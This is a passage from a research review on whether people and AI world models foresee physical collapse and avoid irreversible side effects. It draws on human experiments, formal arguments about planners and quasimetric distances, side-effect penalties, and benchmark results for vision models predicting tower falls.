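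The model acts once a proposal scores above a threshold. If it has considered more than five without acting, it takes the best so far. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{closest approach to the goal with the tool, averaged over simulations}}{\text{closest approach without the tool}}.$$

Suppose the ball would get no closer than 8 centimetres without help, and the four simulations bring it within 2, 4, 1 and 5 centimetres. The average is 3 centimetres, so the score is $1 - 3/8 \approx 0.63$.

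The model made an average of 4.24 attempts per level, compared with 4.48 for people, and its success rates across levels correlated 0.86 with theirs. On ten new levels with 50 new players, the correlation was 0.95 without retuning. Without the simulations, the model wasted attempts on actions that had no chance of working and matched people less closely. This is fairly strong evidence that people choose actions partly by imagining the results.

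However, the score measures only the distance between the red object and the goal. A plan that gets the object into the goal and scatters everything else scores as well as a tidy one. Planners that work from a goal image have the same gap. The game contained nothing worth sparing, so the good fit doesn't show that people are indifferent to side effects. An experimenter could test whether players are tidy without being asked by giving them two equally easy solutions, one of which disturbs much more of the scene.

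The 81% success rate measures foresight together with correction after failure, because resets let players try again. Players usually failed on their first attempt, and some first attempts had almost no effect on the scene, perhaps because the player had run out of ideas and decided to try something. That is sensible when a failure wastes only a few seconds, but it would be a poor way to get a cup out from behind a stack of plates, because a person can't undo the damage once the plates have broken.

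### How long people think before they commit

A person who has only one attempt could compensate by thinking longer. In *Think again?*, Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015) tested whether people run more mental simulations when the outcome is harder to predict. They showed 320 people a ball moving across a box for about three quarters of a second, then covered the screen and asked whether the ball would go through a hole in the wall. People were right 72.4% of the time and took about a second to answer.

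In the proposed rule, a person keeps running simulations until one outcome leads the other by a fixed number. A lead of two fitted best. If each simulation sends the ball into the hole with probability $p$, the expected number of simulations for a lead of two is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

This gives 4 simulations for an even chance and about 2.4 when $p$ is 0.9.

People took longer over shots that divided opinion, and the response times predicted by the lead-of-two rule correlated 0.67 with the real ones. But a model in which people always run one simulation reached 0.66, and it predicted people's answers slightly better. The single-simulation model does this well on response times because each bounce takes time to imagine, and shots with more bounces are also harder to predict. The two models differ clearly only when shots with the same number of bounces are compared.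 For shots with no bounces, the correlation was 0.45 under the lead-of-two rule and 0.09 under the single-simulation model. For shots with one or two bounces, it was just under 0.2 under the rule and near zero under the other model. People probably do think longer when they are unsure, but the evidence that they spend the time on extra simulations is rather weak.

Even if the rule is right, it accounts for uncertainty but not for the stakes. For the stack with a 1 in 120 chance of falling, a person following the rule would nearly always stop after two simulations, and would answer "it will fall" about once in 14,000 tries.

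A more careful person might keep simulating until they foresaw a fall. At those odds, they would need 83 simulations for an even chance of seeing one. Hamrick and colleagues estimated that people take 46 milliseconds to simulate a ball that doesn't bounce, so 83 simulations would take 3.8 seconds. A stack of plates would presumably take longer. Deciding whether to make the detour could therefore take about as long as making it, and a habit of keeping away from china would be simpler.

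### Puzzles in which a wrong move is final

Sokoban, a puzzle game, comes closer to irreversible action. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Li, De Boeck and Li (2020), in *Does planning help for execution?*, gave 266 university students ten Sokoban puzzles, each redesigned so that every first move but one led to failure. The researchers warned students that they couldn't take moves back and advised them to plan before the first one. There was no time limit.

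Depending on the puzzle, between 80% and 96% of the students solved it, but only 119 students solved all ten. The other 147, or 55%, got stuck at least once. The number of puzzles each student solved implies that between 11% and 13% of all attempts failed. Seventy students failed exactly one puzzle, and 11 failed at least five. The students were adults who knew that a mistake was final, could take as long as they wanted, and could see everything in the small scene.

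When students spent longer than expected before the first move of a puzzle, they tended to finish it faster, which suggests that planning helped. But the main analysis covers only the 119 students who never failed, because a student who gets stuck has no completion time. It therefore doesn't show whether longer planning keeps people out of dead ends.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in a larger study, *Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving*. They gave 981 students, from the fifth grade to university, 20 Sokoban puzzles, with one attempt per puzzle. Each older age group solved more puzzles and spent a larger share of its time before the first push, which was the measure of planning. Solving and planning ability correlated at 0.66. This would be expected if planning prevents dead ends, but students who got stuck may have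 kept pushing boxes, which would have lowered their planning scores.

Sokoban tests the second of the robot's three abilities better than any of the tower experiments do. The instructions say that moves are final, but the player still has to judge reachability by working out which pushes make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban doesn't test whether people avoid damage that leaves their own task unaffected. A misplaced box ruins the puzzle, so anyone who wants to finish has a reason to avoid it, whereas the robot can bring down the whole stack of plates and still deliver the cup.

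Block-building experiments have the same limitation. Smith and colleagues review experiments in which people had to build a given arrangement of blocks and could use one hand or both. One model scored each plan by how stable the tower would be at every step, and it predicted how likely people were to use two hands. A later version, which counted physical effort and risk, matched people's judgements of how hard different towers would be to build. Steadying a tower with the other hand is a real precaution against a collapse that the builder foresees, but the tower is what the builder was asked to produce, so its collapse would be a failure at the task rather than a side effect.

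### Foresight and values as sources of caution

When someone does go round a stack of plates, there are at least two explanations. They may have foreseen that it would fall, or they may already know that plates matter to the people who own them. The account of planning that Smith and colleagues give keeps the two apart. A person chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s p(s)\, L\big(a, \Phi(s)\big),$$

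where $p(s)$ is how likely the person thinks each possible arrangement of the scene is, $\Phi$ is the physics engine's prediction, and $L$ is the cost of the action and its outcome. Foresight is in $\Phi$. The value of the plates can only enter through $L$.

A single act of avoidance doesn't reveal how likely a person thought an accident was or how much they wanted to prevent it. Suppose someone sees a 1 in 20 chance of knocking over a stack, and going round it takes 5 seconds. If the stack is china they would give up 600 seconds to keep intact, walking straight past means an expected loss of 30 seconds, so they go round. If it is empty boxes that take 20 seconds to restack, the expected loss is 1 second, so they walk straight past, even though their prediction is the same. Someone else may value the china just as highly but walk straight past it because they put the chance of a fall at 1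 in 1,000.

A third explanation is that people keep away from china out of habit. To separate the three, an experimenter would have to vary both how steady a stack is and what it is made of, while giving people an unrelated errand. The table shows which stacks people would walk around under each explanation.

| Source of caution | Steady boxes | Wobbly boxes | Steady china | Wobbly china |
|---|---|---|---|---|
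| Foresight of a fall, whatever the cost | no | yes | no | yes |
| A habit of avoiding china | no | no | yes | yes |
| Foresight weighed by value | no | no | no | yes |

Experimenters could also tell people that the china is theirs or a stranger's, to see how much they care about other people's losses. They could compare the plates with a stack of boxes that takes as much trouble to put right, to see whether people care that damage is permanent, apart from the trouble of fixing it.

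None of the experiments described here makes these comparisons or measures whether people spontaneously avoid irreversible side effects. They provide a human standard for predicting what an action will do and, in Sokoban, for recognising a dead end, but not for avoiding damage to things the task didn't mention. An AI system that fails to go round the plates may well be doing worse than people would, though we can't tell from these studies how much worse, or whether people would use foresight to avoid the plates.

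Differences in people's ability to predict physical events offer one indirect clue to how they avoid breaking things. Mitko and Fischer (2020), in *When it all falls down*, asked 100 people to predict, for each of 48 toppling block towers, which side of a platform most of the blocks would land on. Scores ranged from near chance to near perfect. Scores on two halves of the test correlated only 0.50, so part of that spread was luck, but much of it reflected lasting differences in skill. If people avoid breaking dishes mainly by simulating how they would fall, low scorers should break considerably more than high scorers. If people rely mostly on habit and on knowing what dishes are worth, the two groups should break about the same number.

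## Formal arguments about what a predictor needs before it can avoid irreversible harm

The experiments on people don't show whether foresight alone makes anyone careful. For an artificial planner, we can partly answer that question with simple mathematics. We assume its world model is as good as its training allows, work out what the planner would do, and see which failures better prediction would fix.

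### An average of two futures hides the fall

Chowdhury and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to reach a goal on the far side of some ice. The direct path takes 10 steps. Halfway across, the ice gives way with probability 0.5, and the agent is then stuck until the episode ends at step 50. A path around the ice takes 20 steps and is safe. If a failed episode counts as its full 50 steps, the expected time over the ice is

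$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30,$$

so the agent should go around.

A world model trained on squared error can't support this calculation. Suppose its code for the outcome is a single number, 1 for an agent that has crossed and 0 for an agent in the water. If the model always predicts 1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. If it predicts 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 every time. Training therefore favours 0.5, although no agent ever ends up there. In general, if $z_c$ is the code for crossing, $z_f$ the code for falling and $p$ the chance of a fall, the average error

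$$(1-p)\,\lVert \hat z - z_c\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert \hat z - z_f\rVert^2$$

is smallest at $\hat z = (1-p)\,z_c + p\,z_f$, the mean of the two outcomes. The planner gets one imagined future, which ends at this in-between point and contains no fall. It compares 10 steps with 20 and takes the ice.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that even a cleverer planner can't, in general, tell from the odd midpoint that something is wrong. They compare two worlds. World B is the icy one, except that the ice gives way at the first step, which leaves the totals unchanged. In world A, the same first step always leads to a harmless place whose code happens to be the midpoint, and the goal is still 10 steps away in all. The average prediction is identical in both worlds, so a planner that relies only on averages must take the direct path with the same probability $q$ in each. Going around wastes 10 steps in A,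 and taking the ice wastes 10 in B. The planner therefore loses $10(1-q)$ steps in A and $10q$ in B, which add up to 10 whatever $q$ is. More search doesn't change this, and replanning doesn't help because the first step commits the agent to a route.

The theorem shows that no such planner does well in both worlds, but a planner can still do well in one of them. For example, one that always goes around is right in B. The theorem also requires a harmless state at exactly the midpoint. In a real latent space, that point may resemble nothing in the training data, and a monitor for out-of-distribution codes might then raise an alarm. Finally, the outcome has to be uncertain, but this requirement is easily met. If two stacks of plates look the same to the camera and only one of them falls, the model has to treat the fall as chance.

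The obvious remedy is to sample several possible futures for each plan instead of one. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a planner then loses nothing in either world, provided it has unlimited exact samples and knows the exact time to the goal. With eight samples, it would miss a fall on the ice only once in 256 tries, but it would miss less likely accidents more often, as would a person who runs only a few mental simulations.

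Whether the ice is worth avoiding also depends on the length of the episode. With 50 steps, it is worth avoiding when the chance of a fall is above 1 in 4. With 500 steps, that threshold would drop to 1 in 49, though the ice would be no more dangerous. The episode length determines how much a fall matters, so a designer who sets it has supplied something close to a cost signal, perhaps without meaning to.

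### A distance that is the same both ways cannot say "no way back"

Suppose the planner does sample futures and half of them show the fall. It still has to score them, and it does so by estimating how far each one ends from the goal. Write $z$ for the agent on the ice, $z'$ for the agent in the water, $g$ for the goal and $d$ for a learned estimate of the number of steps between two situations. Falling takes one step, so $d(z,z') \le 1$. If $d$ is symmetric, the way back has the same length, so $d(z',z) \le 1$ as well. The triangle inequality, which requires that a detour through $z$ is never shorter than the direct way, then gives

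$$d(z',g) \;\le\; d(z',z) + d(z,g) \;\le\; 1 + d(z,g).$$

A fall can therefore add at most one step to the distance from the goal, although the agent will never reach it. Halfway over the ice the goal is 5 steps away, so an agent that falls in there counts as at most 6 steps away. That future scores at most 12, which includes the 5 steps already taken and 1 for the fall. A safe crossing scores 10. The planner predicts a fall in half of its futures, so crossing scores at most 11 on average. The planner chooses to cross because the detour scores 20.

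Chowdhury and colleagues extend the bound to a whole plan. Their score also counts the steps a plan takes before it arrives, and a fall can add at most $3H$ to the score of a plan of $H$ steps. For a five-step plan, a fall can add at most 15, whether the episode lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

The bound applies to distances that estimate time. Many planners instead use the straight-line distance between codes, where one step can cover more than one unit. Such a distance might happen to put the water far from the goal, but a designer can't count on this just because the model predicts well. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction doesn't determine which of two situations is nearer to a third. For example, if the goal's code is (0, 0) and two plans end at (3, 0) and (0, 4), the first plan ends nearer. If the first number in every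 code is doubled and the predictor is adjusted to match, it predicts exactly as well as before, but the first plan now ends 6 away and the second is nearer. A training term that keeps the codes evenly spread out, like the one Maes and colleagues use, limits this kind of stretching, but it doesn't refer to time or to whether there is a way back. Sommer and Schilling add that straight-line distance may still work well, though the model's accuracy doesn't establish whether it does.

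A quasimetric keeps the triangle inequality and drops the symmetry. The fall can then have length 1 and the way back length 50, and the inequality says only that the agent in the water is at most 55 steps from the goal, which is no obstacle to a correct score. Hu gives a simple formula of this kind, which counts only the coordinates that increase on the way from $x$ to $y$:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(y_i - x_i,\, 0).$$

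If an upright cup has the code (2, 9) and a tipped cup has the code (3, 0), the distance from upright to tipped is 1 and the distance back is 9.

A quasimetric allows the distance back to be longer than the distance there, but training has to produce that difference. In Chowdhury and colleagues' method, training pushes randomly chosen frames apart while keeping consecutive frames within one step of each other. The distance into the water stays short because the recordings include falls. No recording shows a way out, so the return distance grows to a cap. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the learned distance is the smallest number of recorded steps from one situation to the other, up to that cap. If the cap is at least the length of the episode, a fall counts as losing the whole episode, so the planner goes around the water.

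### "Never reversed in the data" is weaker than "cannot be reversed"

The ideal result counts recorded steps. To infer real irreversibility from this count, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the recordings contain every possible transition. Recordings of a kitchen will not contain them all. If nobody in them picks a napkin up off the floor, the recorded path back is as long for a dropped napkin as for a smashed plate.

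Random behaviour makes this worse, because it rarely undoes anything complicated. Hu trains on 50,000 steps in which an agent picks among five actions at random. Suppose undoing a push takes one particular sequence of eight actions. From the right starting point, a random agent produces that sequence on average once in $5^8 = 390{,}625$ tries. Even if every recorded step began at the right point, we would expect to see the push undone only 0.13 times in the whole dataset. A distance learned from this data could easily make the push look irreversible when eight actions would undo it.

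The triangle inequality helps somewhat, because it lets a quasimetric combine the eight moves into a way back even if they occur separately in different episodes and no single episode contains the whole route. The end of each move must match the start of the next, but Chowdhury and colleagues note that two episodes rarely share exactly the same code. Whether the moves can be linked therefore depends on how well the network generalises.

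Recordings can also make irreversible damage look reversible. If someone sweeps up the broken plates and puts identical new ones on the shelf, the video shows broken plates followed by whole ones. A model could learn from this that the damage is quickly undone, even though the robot has no way to undo it. This mistake is worse than treating a dropped napkin as a disaster, which only wastes some time, because it can lead the robot to break plates.

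### Ice blocks the goal, but a vase need not

Chowdhury and colleagues define an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain the goal. Their theory therefore covers only outcomes that prevent the agent from completing its own task, such as a misplaced box in Sokoban or a fall through the ice. Many side effects do not affect the agent's task, so they fall outside the theory.

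In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the vase example, the agent only has to reach a distant point as quickly as possible. If the path through the vase takes 10 steps, the path around it takes 14, and breaking the vase doesn't slow the agent down, a planner that minimises time to the goal will break the vase.

Better foresight doesn't change this. With a perfect world model, unlimited samples and an exact quasimetric, the planner would predict that the vase will break, and its quasimetric would give a distance of at least 50 steps from broken back to intact. But the planner would never use that distance, because the task doesn't involve restoring the vase. It has the first two of the three abilities that the robot beside the plates needs, but lacks the third. The argument assumes only that breaking the vase doesn't affect arrival at the goal and that the score counts only arrival. So a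 planner that learns to avoid ice, pits and locked doors has shown that it can avoid obstacles, but we can't infer that it would avoid breaking a vase.

If the instruction is replaced with a goal image that shows the agent at the far point and the vase intact, breaking the vase means missing the goal, as with the photograph of the cup and the plates. The path through the vase now scores 50 and the path around it scores 14, so the planner goes around. The image adds a preference for intact vases, whether or not the person who took it was thinking about the vase.

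That preference is crude. If the vase breaks only with probability $q$, the short path scores $10 + 40q$, which is less than 14 whenever $q$ is below 0.1. The planner will therefore accept any risk below 1 in 10, whether the object is an heirloom or a paper cup. The image also specifies everything else in the frame. If a candle on the table has burned down since someone took the picture, no plan can reach the goal exactly, so every plan scores 50 and the scores no longer favor sparing the vase. If the picture showed the vase broken in an earlier accident, the scores would favor breaking it. Learned distances are less all-or-nothing than this example, but any experiment that uses goal states raises the same question of what those states show. Hu's longer planning tests, for instance, use as goals only states that an agent reached by safe steps, so the goal never shows a tipped cup.

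### Irreversible and harmful are different properties

A designer could respond by penalizing the agent for every irreversible transition, whether or not it blocks the goal. That would save the vase, but it would also penalize irreversible changes that people want, such as breaking eggs for an omelette or cutting a birthday cake.

The same difficulty arises in environmental law. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every act is irreversible in one sense, because the time it took is gone. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible in a stronger sense, but it calls for no special precautions. Sunstein argues that irreversibility justifies precautions only if the change is for the worse and large enough to matter. Checking whether an agent can still return to its starting state tests neither condition. For example, Krakovna and colleagues observe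 that the starting state is equally out of reach after an agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

Some actions, on the other hand, are easy to undo but still cause serious harm. A software agent that wrongly freezes a bank account can unfreeze it with one command a month later, but by then the owner may have missed a rent payment. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of such agents by how far they can be undone, but do not use this scale as a substitute for severity. An action that can be compensated for may still hurt people before the compensation arrives.

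One refinement is to measure the cost of undoing an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent for which returning a parcel costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Putting an item in the cart costs 1 to undo. Undoing an order after the item has shipped costs 12, because the agent must return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart. The item may also sell out before the agent can add it again. Under the paper's assumptions, repeated attempts will eventually succeed, but the total cost has no upper limit in the worst case. Under a yes-or-no test, both actions would count as reversible. The cost of undoing is more informative, but it still doesn't measure harm, since putting a shuffled pack of cards back in its old order would take several minutes even though nobody wants the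 old order back.

In *Reversible changes* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that reversibility depends on what people care about. In one example, a robot can save time by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. The robot can refill the bucket from the pool afterwards, which undoes the kick if people care only about the amount of water. Undoing it is difficult if the water had a careful balance of salts for some industrial process, and impossible if the water came from the last bath of somebody's late husband. Manson (2007) raises a similar issue about the language of environmental policy. He separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. In a learned world model, the encoder determines by default which changes count as reversible. Salt doesn't show up in a camera frame,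 so the refilled bucket gets nearly the same code as the original and the kick looks reversible.

In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Krakovna summarised the objection that a measure that ignores values can't distinguish a bucket that matters to someone from one that doesn't. The reasoning has the same form as the theorem about averages. If two worlds have the same transitions but different preferences, a rule that uses only the transitions must prescribe the same action in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. This proves that the rule needs some information about preferences, but not how much.

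In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to formalise "harm" for a planning program. Later definitions still rely on an outside value judgement. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) compares two formal definitions and finds that one ranks actions consistently once someone has specified a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is.

### Caution when the values are unknown

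Irreversibility may still be a good proxy for harm when an agent doesn't know what people value. The calculation for the five-second detour around the plates applies here too, with the chance that the water matters to someone replacing the chance of a fall. A robot that knows nothing about this bucket should probably go around it, because the detour takes little time and spilling the water might do a lot of harm.

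Armstrong answers that almost anything is useful to somebody. An agent that avoided every action that might do irreparable harm under some set of values would therefore never act. The detour calculation escapes this problem only because it includes the probability and size of the loss, both of which are rough estimates of what people value.

Sunstein describes a more careful version of the argument, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made in 1974 about whether to log a redwood forest. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth but may find out, it is worth paying something to wait, because they can still log the forest later but can't restore it once it is felled. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value".

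The same reasoning applies to a robot that has to clear out a box of old papers. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the papers matter, in which case shredding them is a loss of 100, and that keeping them forever is a loss of 20 because of the space they take up. Shredding them now has an expected loss of 10. Storing them overnight and asking the owner is a loss of 5, plus a 1 in 10 chance of having to keep them, for an expected loss of $5 + 0.1 \times 20 = 7$. The robot should therefore wait. If there were nobody to ask, it should shred the papers, because an expected loss of 10 is better than a certain loss of 20. So the irreversibility of shredding justifies keeping the papers only if the robot can expect to learn more.

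The argument also works best when only one of the choices is irreversible. Sunstein notes that every option may carry irreversible losses, as when a country avoids fossil fuels by building nuclear plants that pose permanent risks. Similarly, if the robot is on its way to turn off an overflowing bath, taking four extra steps to avoid the vase may give the water time to ruin the owner's ceiling.

### Keeping options open for later tasks

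Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give a second reply in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, so that nobody has to list the side effects.

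Rewarding an agent for staying able to do possible later tasks handles the size of a side effect better than rewarding reversibility does. A reward for being able to return to the starting state treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire alike, because both make that state unreachable. Suppose instead that the reward covers 20 possible later tasks, of which one needs that egg and all 20 need a kitchen. Breaking the egg then reduces the reward by a twentieth, and the fire reduces it to zero. Rewarding reversibility is the special case in which the only later task is to restore the starting state.

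The method still needs a designer to choose how much weight to give the reward for future tasks. In the vase example, if breaking the vase rules out 2 of the 20 tasks, the agent loses a tenth of that reward, so it will take the 4-step detour only if the whole reward is worth more than 40 steps. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) set the weight as high as they can without stopping the agent from finishing its current task.

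Their method also depends on which later tasks the agent considers. They treat every possible end state as equally likely to be the next goal, so they don't need to know what people want, but a chipped mug gets the same weight as an heirloom. An agent rewarded for keeping later tasks possible also has an incentive to take food away from someone who is eating it, since a later task might need the food. They remove this incentive by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default course of action, such as doing nothing. They prove that this works when outcomes are deterministic, and they assume that someone supplies the default.

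Armstrong's bucket is a hard case for this approach. Michael Cohen suggested in the discussion that for most goals, losing the water is about as bad as paying to replace it. An agent that considers many goals would protect an expensive salt mixture without knowing human preferences. It wouldn't protect the bathwater, which is cheap to replace for nearly every purpose except the one that matters. Alex Turner, who had proposed a related penalty, thought the example missed the purpose of such measures, which is to stop an agent from catastrophically taking power away from people.

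Krakovna suggested giving some states more weight than others, inferring the weights from how people have arranged their surroundings. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. Armstrong largely agrees, arguing that an agent needs some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact. How much an agent can learn about these preferences from the surroundings will vary. It might infer from a sealed, labelled bucket on a shelf that someone cares about the water, but it couldn't infer this from a bucket that its owner has left beside the pool.

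## Tests of whether trained models predict collapse as people do

The formal arguments mostly assume that a model predicts as well as its training allows. To test how well trained models actually predict a collapse, researchers show a model a picture or a short video and ask what will happen next. In nearly all of these tests, the model has no actions to choose from.

The results measure a model's agreement with physics (accuracy), its agreement with people (whether or not they are right), and the mistakes it shares with them. A model that was always right would agree with people only as often as they are right, and would share none of their mistakes.

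### Networks trained on towers in 2016

In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) used a game engine to simulate 180,000 stacks of two to four cubes, half of them stable. They varied the camera position, lighting and background at random. Their network, PhysNet, received one picture of each stack before anything moved, and learned to predict whether the stack would fall and where each block would be up to four seconds later. It correctly predicted whether the stack would fall for 89.1% of new simulated stacks.

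PhysNet was also tested on 493 filmed stacks of painted wooden cubes. It was right about 66.7% of them, and a network that predicted only whether the stack would fall reached 69.0%. Ten people judged a sample of the pictures. PhysNet did better than all of them on simulated stacks and about as well as they did on real ones. On the real stacks, its confidence in a fall correlated 0.69 with the share of people who predicted one, while that share correlated 0.60 with what happened. PhysNet may therefore have been uncertain about the same stacks as people were. But almost any method could be uncertain about a stack with a large overhang, so this isn't much evidence that PhysNet works the way people do.

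A general similarity score can be high even when a prediction misses a collapse. Lerer and colleagues compared the predicted final position of each block with the real one and scored the overlap. PhysNet got 75.4%, but a prediction that no block ever moves got 72.0%, even though half the stacks fell. They call this measure problematic and also report one based on probabilities, on which the no-movement prediction fails completely.

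*To Fall Or Not To Fall* (Li, Azimi and colleagues, 2016) used larger towers, with 4 to 14 blocks. For flat towers of equal blocks, the network's accuracy fell from 93.0% with 4 blocks to 71.2% with 14. When it was trained on towers of 4 and 6 blocks and tested on towers of 10 and 14, its accuracy was 69.9%. Eight people judged a sample covering 16 kinds of tower, and a network trained on all 16 did better than people on 13. People tended to misjudge tall towers, while the network tended to misjudge towers in which some blocks hid others.

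Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 pictures of four-block piles, then tested them on piles with different numbers of blocks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their most accurate network, the noisy simulation and people.

| | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on four blocks | 51.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Noisy simulation | 72.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
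| People | 76.5 | 68.5 | 59.0 |

Both people and the simulation were more accurate on smaller piles. The network's accuracy dropped to chance when a block was removed. PhysNet did much better on a similar test. Lerer and colleagues trained it on stacks of two and four blocks, and it predicted the outcome correctly for 84.5% of stacks of three. Perhaps training on two sizes stopped PhysNet from relying on cues that work for only one size, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

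Zhang and colleagues also found that the networks lacked people's bias towards predicting a fall. A network trained on only 1,000 pictures was right 68.7% of the time, close to people's 65.5%. But it did about equally well on stable and unstable piles, so its mistakes differed from people's.

### Vision-language models that learn one kind of tower

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Such models have learned from far more varied material than the 2016 networks, so they might cope better with unfamiliar towers. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested this on two versions of Qwen2-VL, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Before any extra training, both performed at about chance. The researchers then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrow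 task) with 10,000 simulated pictures and the correct answers.

One task was to say whether a tower of two to seven blocks would fall. After fine-tuning on towers of two to four blocks, the models correctly judged 68% to 83% of new towers of those sizes. Their accuracy dropped on taller towers but stayed higher than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on towers of five to seven blocks gave no better results on those taller towers than fine-tuning on the shorter ones. Taller towers are also harder for people, who averaged 71% on three blocks, 56% on seven and 63% overall.

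The models did worse on pictures that looked different from the ones they were trained on. The researchers tested them on 100 of Lerer and colleagues' photographs of real wooden towers. The larger model, fine-tuned on simulated towers of two to four blocks, did better than chance only on photographs of four-block towers.

The other task was to predict whether any block in a pyramid of 3 to 15 blocks would fall if the one red block weren't there. *Mental Jenga* asked people much the same question. People were right 72% of the time, and the larger model improved at every pyramid size after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on either pyramids or towers didn't help with the other. This is odd, because once a three-block pyramid loses a bottom block, the question is whether the remaining two will stand. The models could learn both tasks when the researchers trained them on a mix of the pictures, so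 model size alone doesn't explain the failure. The models fine-tuned on one task had probably learned cues that worked only for that kind of picture.

### Training a model to agree with people

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2025) also compared each model's answers with those of individual people, using a version of kappa in which 1 means perfect agreement. The larger model, fine-tuned on small towers, had an average kappa of 0.17 with people on the simulated towers, 0.10 on the photographs and 0.01 on the pyramids.

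They then fine-tuned a model on people's answers instead of the correct ones. These answers were wrong for more than a third of the pictures. Kappa rose to 0.35 on the simulated towers and 0.31 on the photographs, but stayed at about zero on the pyramids. The model also became much better at predicting which towers really fall, including towers taller than those it had trained on.

So a model can learn to give answers more like people's, and to some extent make similar mistakes, by imitating them. This model had no built-in physics engine, and its failure on the pyramids makes it unlikely that it had learned a general one. Even high agreement with people would therefore be weak evidence of human-like simulation if the model had trained on their answers. Agreement on a new task would be better evidence, but this model did not show any.

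### Learning by moving blocks

People learn about stacks partly by building them and knocking them over. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested whether practice of this kind would give a model more general knowledge. They mainly used Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, and compared two kinds of training:

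- In learning by trial and error, the model produced 16 answers for each picture. A formula scored each answer, and training made the better ones more likely.
- In learning from examples, the model received the correct answer for each picture and learned to reproduce it.

The tasks used towers of two to four cubes with one cube out of place. In one task the model judged whether the tower was stable. In others it gave the distance to move the misplaced cube, which was either on top of the tower or on the floor beside it.

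Training by trial and error gave 94.3% accuracy on the stability task, and training on examples gave 96.9%. On centring the top cube, the two models, one trained each way, scored within a thousandth of a point of the maximum of 20. But the same two models scored slightly below zero when the misplaced cube was on the floor instead, although the answer was still a sideways distance and only its size had changed.

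Some learning transferred between centring the top cube and judging stability, since both depend on how far the cube is from the centre. After learning from examples to centre the cube, the model judged stability correctly 62.4% of the time. After learning by trial and error, it was correct 62.4% of the time according to the paper's text but 78.8% according to its results table, so it is unclear whether trial and error worked better than examples here. It had no consistent advantage elsewhere. When the model learned the task by seeing the results of earlier moves before choosing its own, what it learned didn't transfer even to the single-picture version of the same task.

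On 100 photographs of real towers, the two models trained to judge stability were right 60% and 59% of the time, both below the human average. With so few photographs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The simpler networks from 2016 had reached 67% to 69% on the larger set these photographs came from. Those networks were trained on simulated pictures that varied in lighting, background and viewpoint, while the 2026 study kept the camera fixed and moved one cube in an otherwise perfect stack. The models in the two vision-language studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might generalise better.

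The researchers also found that a simple classifier could predict a tower's stability from the model's internal activity, even before the extra training, when the model's own answers were much less accurate. They warn that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to determine the answer. Still, the internal activity contained information that the model didn't use in its answers. A planner might similarly represent the difference between fallen plates and shifted ones without using it.

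This is the only study here in which a model's own action could make a tower fall. When the model had to centre the top cube, a move that left the tower unstable scored between −2 and 0, a smaller penalty than the −5 for an answer that the program couldn't read. The next picture showed a new tower whether or not the last one had fallen.

### Human-level accuracy on Physion

*Physion* tests whether video models can predict if two marked objects will touch, given the start of a simulated scene rather than a single picture. When it appeared in 2021, models that worked from video did far worse than people. Models that received the objects' exact physical state came closest to human behaviour.

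Li and colleagues (2026) found almost no gap in overall accuracy. They tested V-JEPA 2 on 1,200 scenes, each of which about 100 people had also judged. For comparison, they tested DINOv2, which learned from still images and processes each frame separately. They left each model's encoder unchanged and trained a small network on about 8,000 labelled scenes to predict the answer from the encoder's codes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

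| Type of scene | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | 80.3 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| Linked objects | 75.6 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8 | 70.6 | 80.3 |
| Containers | 80.8 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| Dropped objects | 69.7 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Cloth | 60.9 | 61.1 | 67.7 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 74.6 | 87.7 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 57.5 | 68.7 |
| All scenes | 73.2 | 66.9 | 74.2 |

V-JEPA 2 did better than people on towers, and DINOv2 came within about three points of people's score without having learned from video. A model evidently doesn't need to simulate the fall to score well on this question. The test didn't use V-JEPA 2's ability to simulate either, because the answers came from its encoder and not from its predictor, which produces imagined futures.

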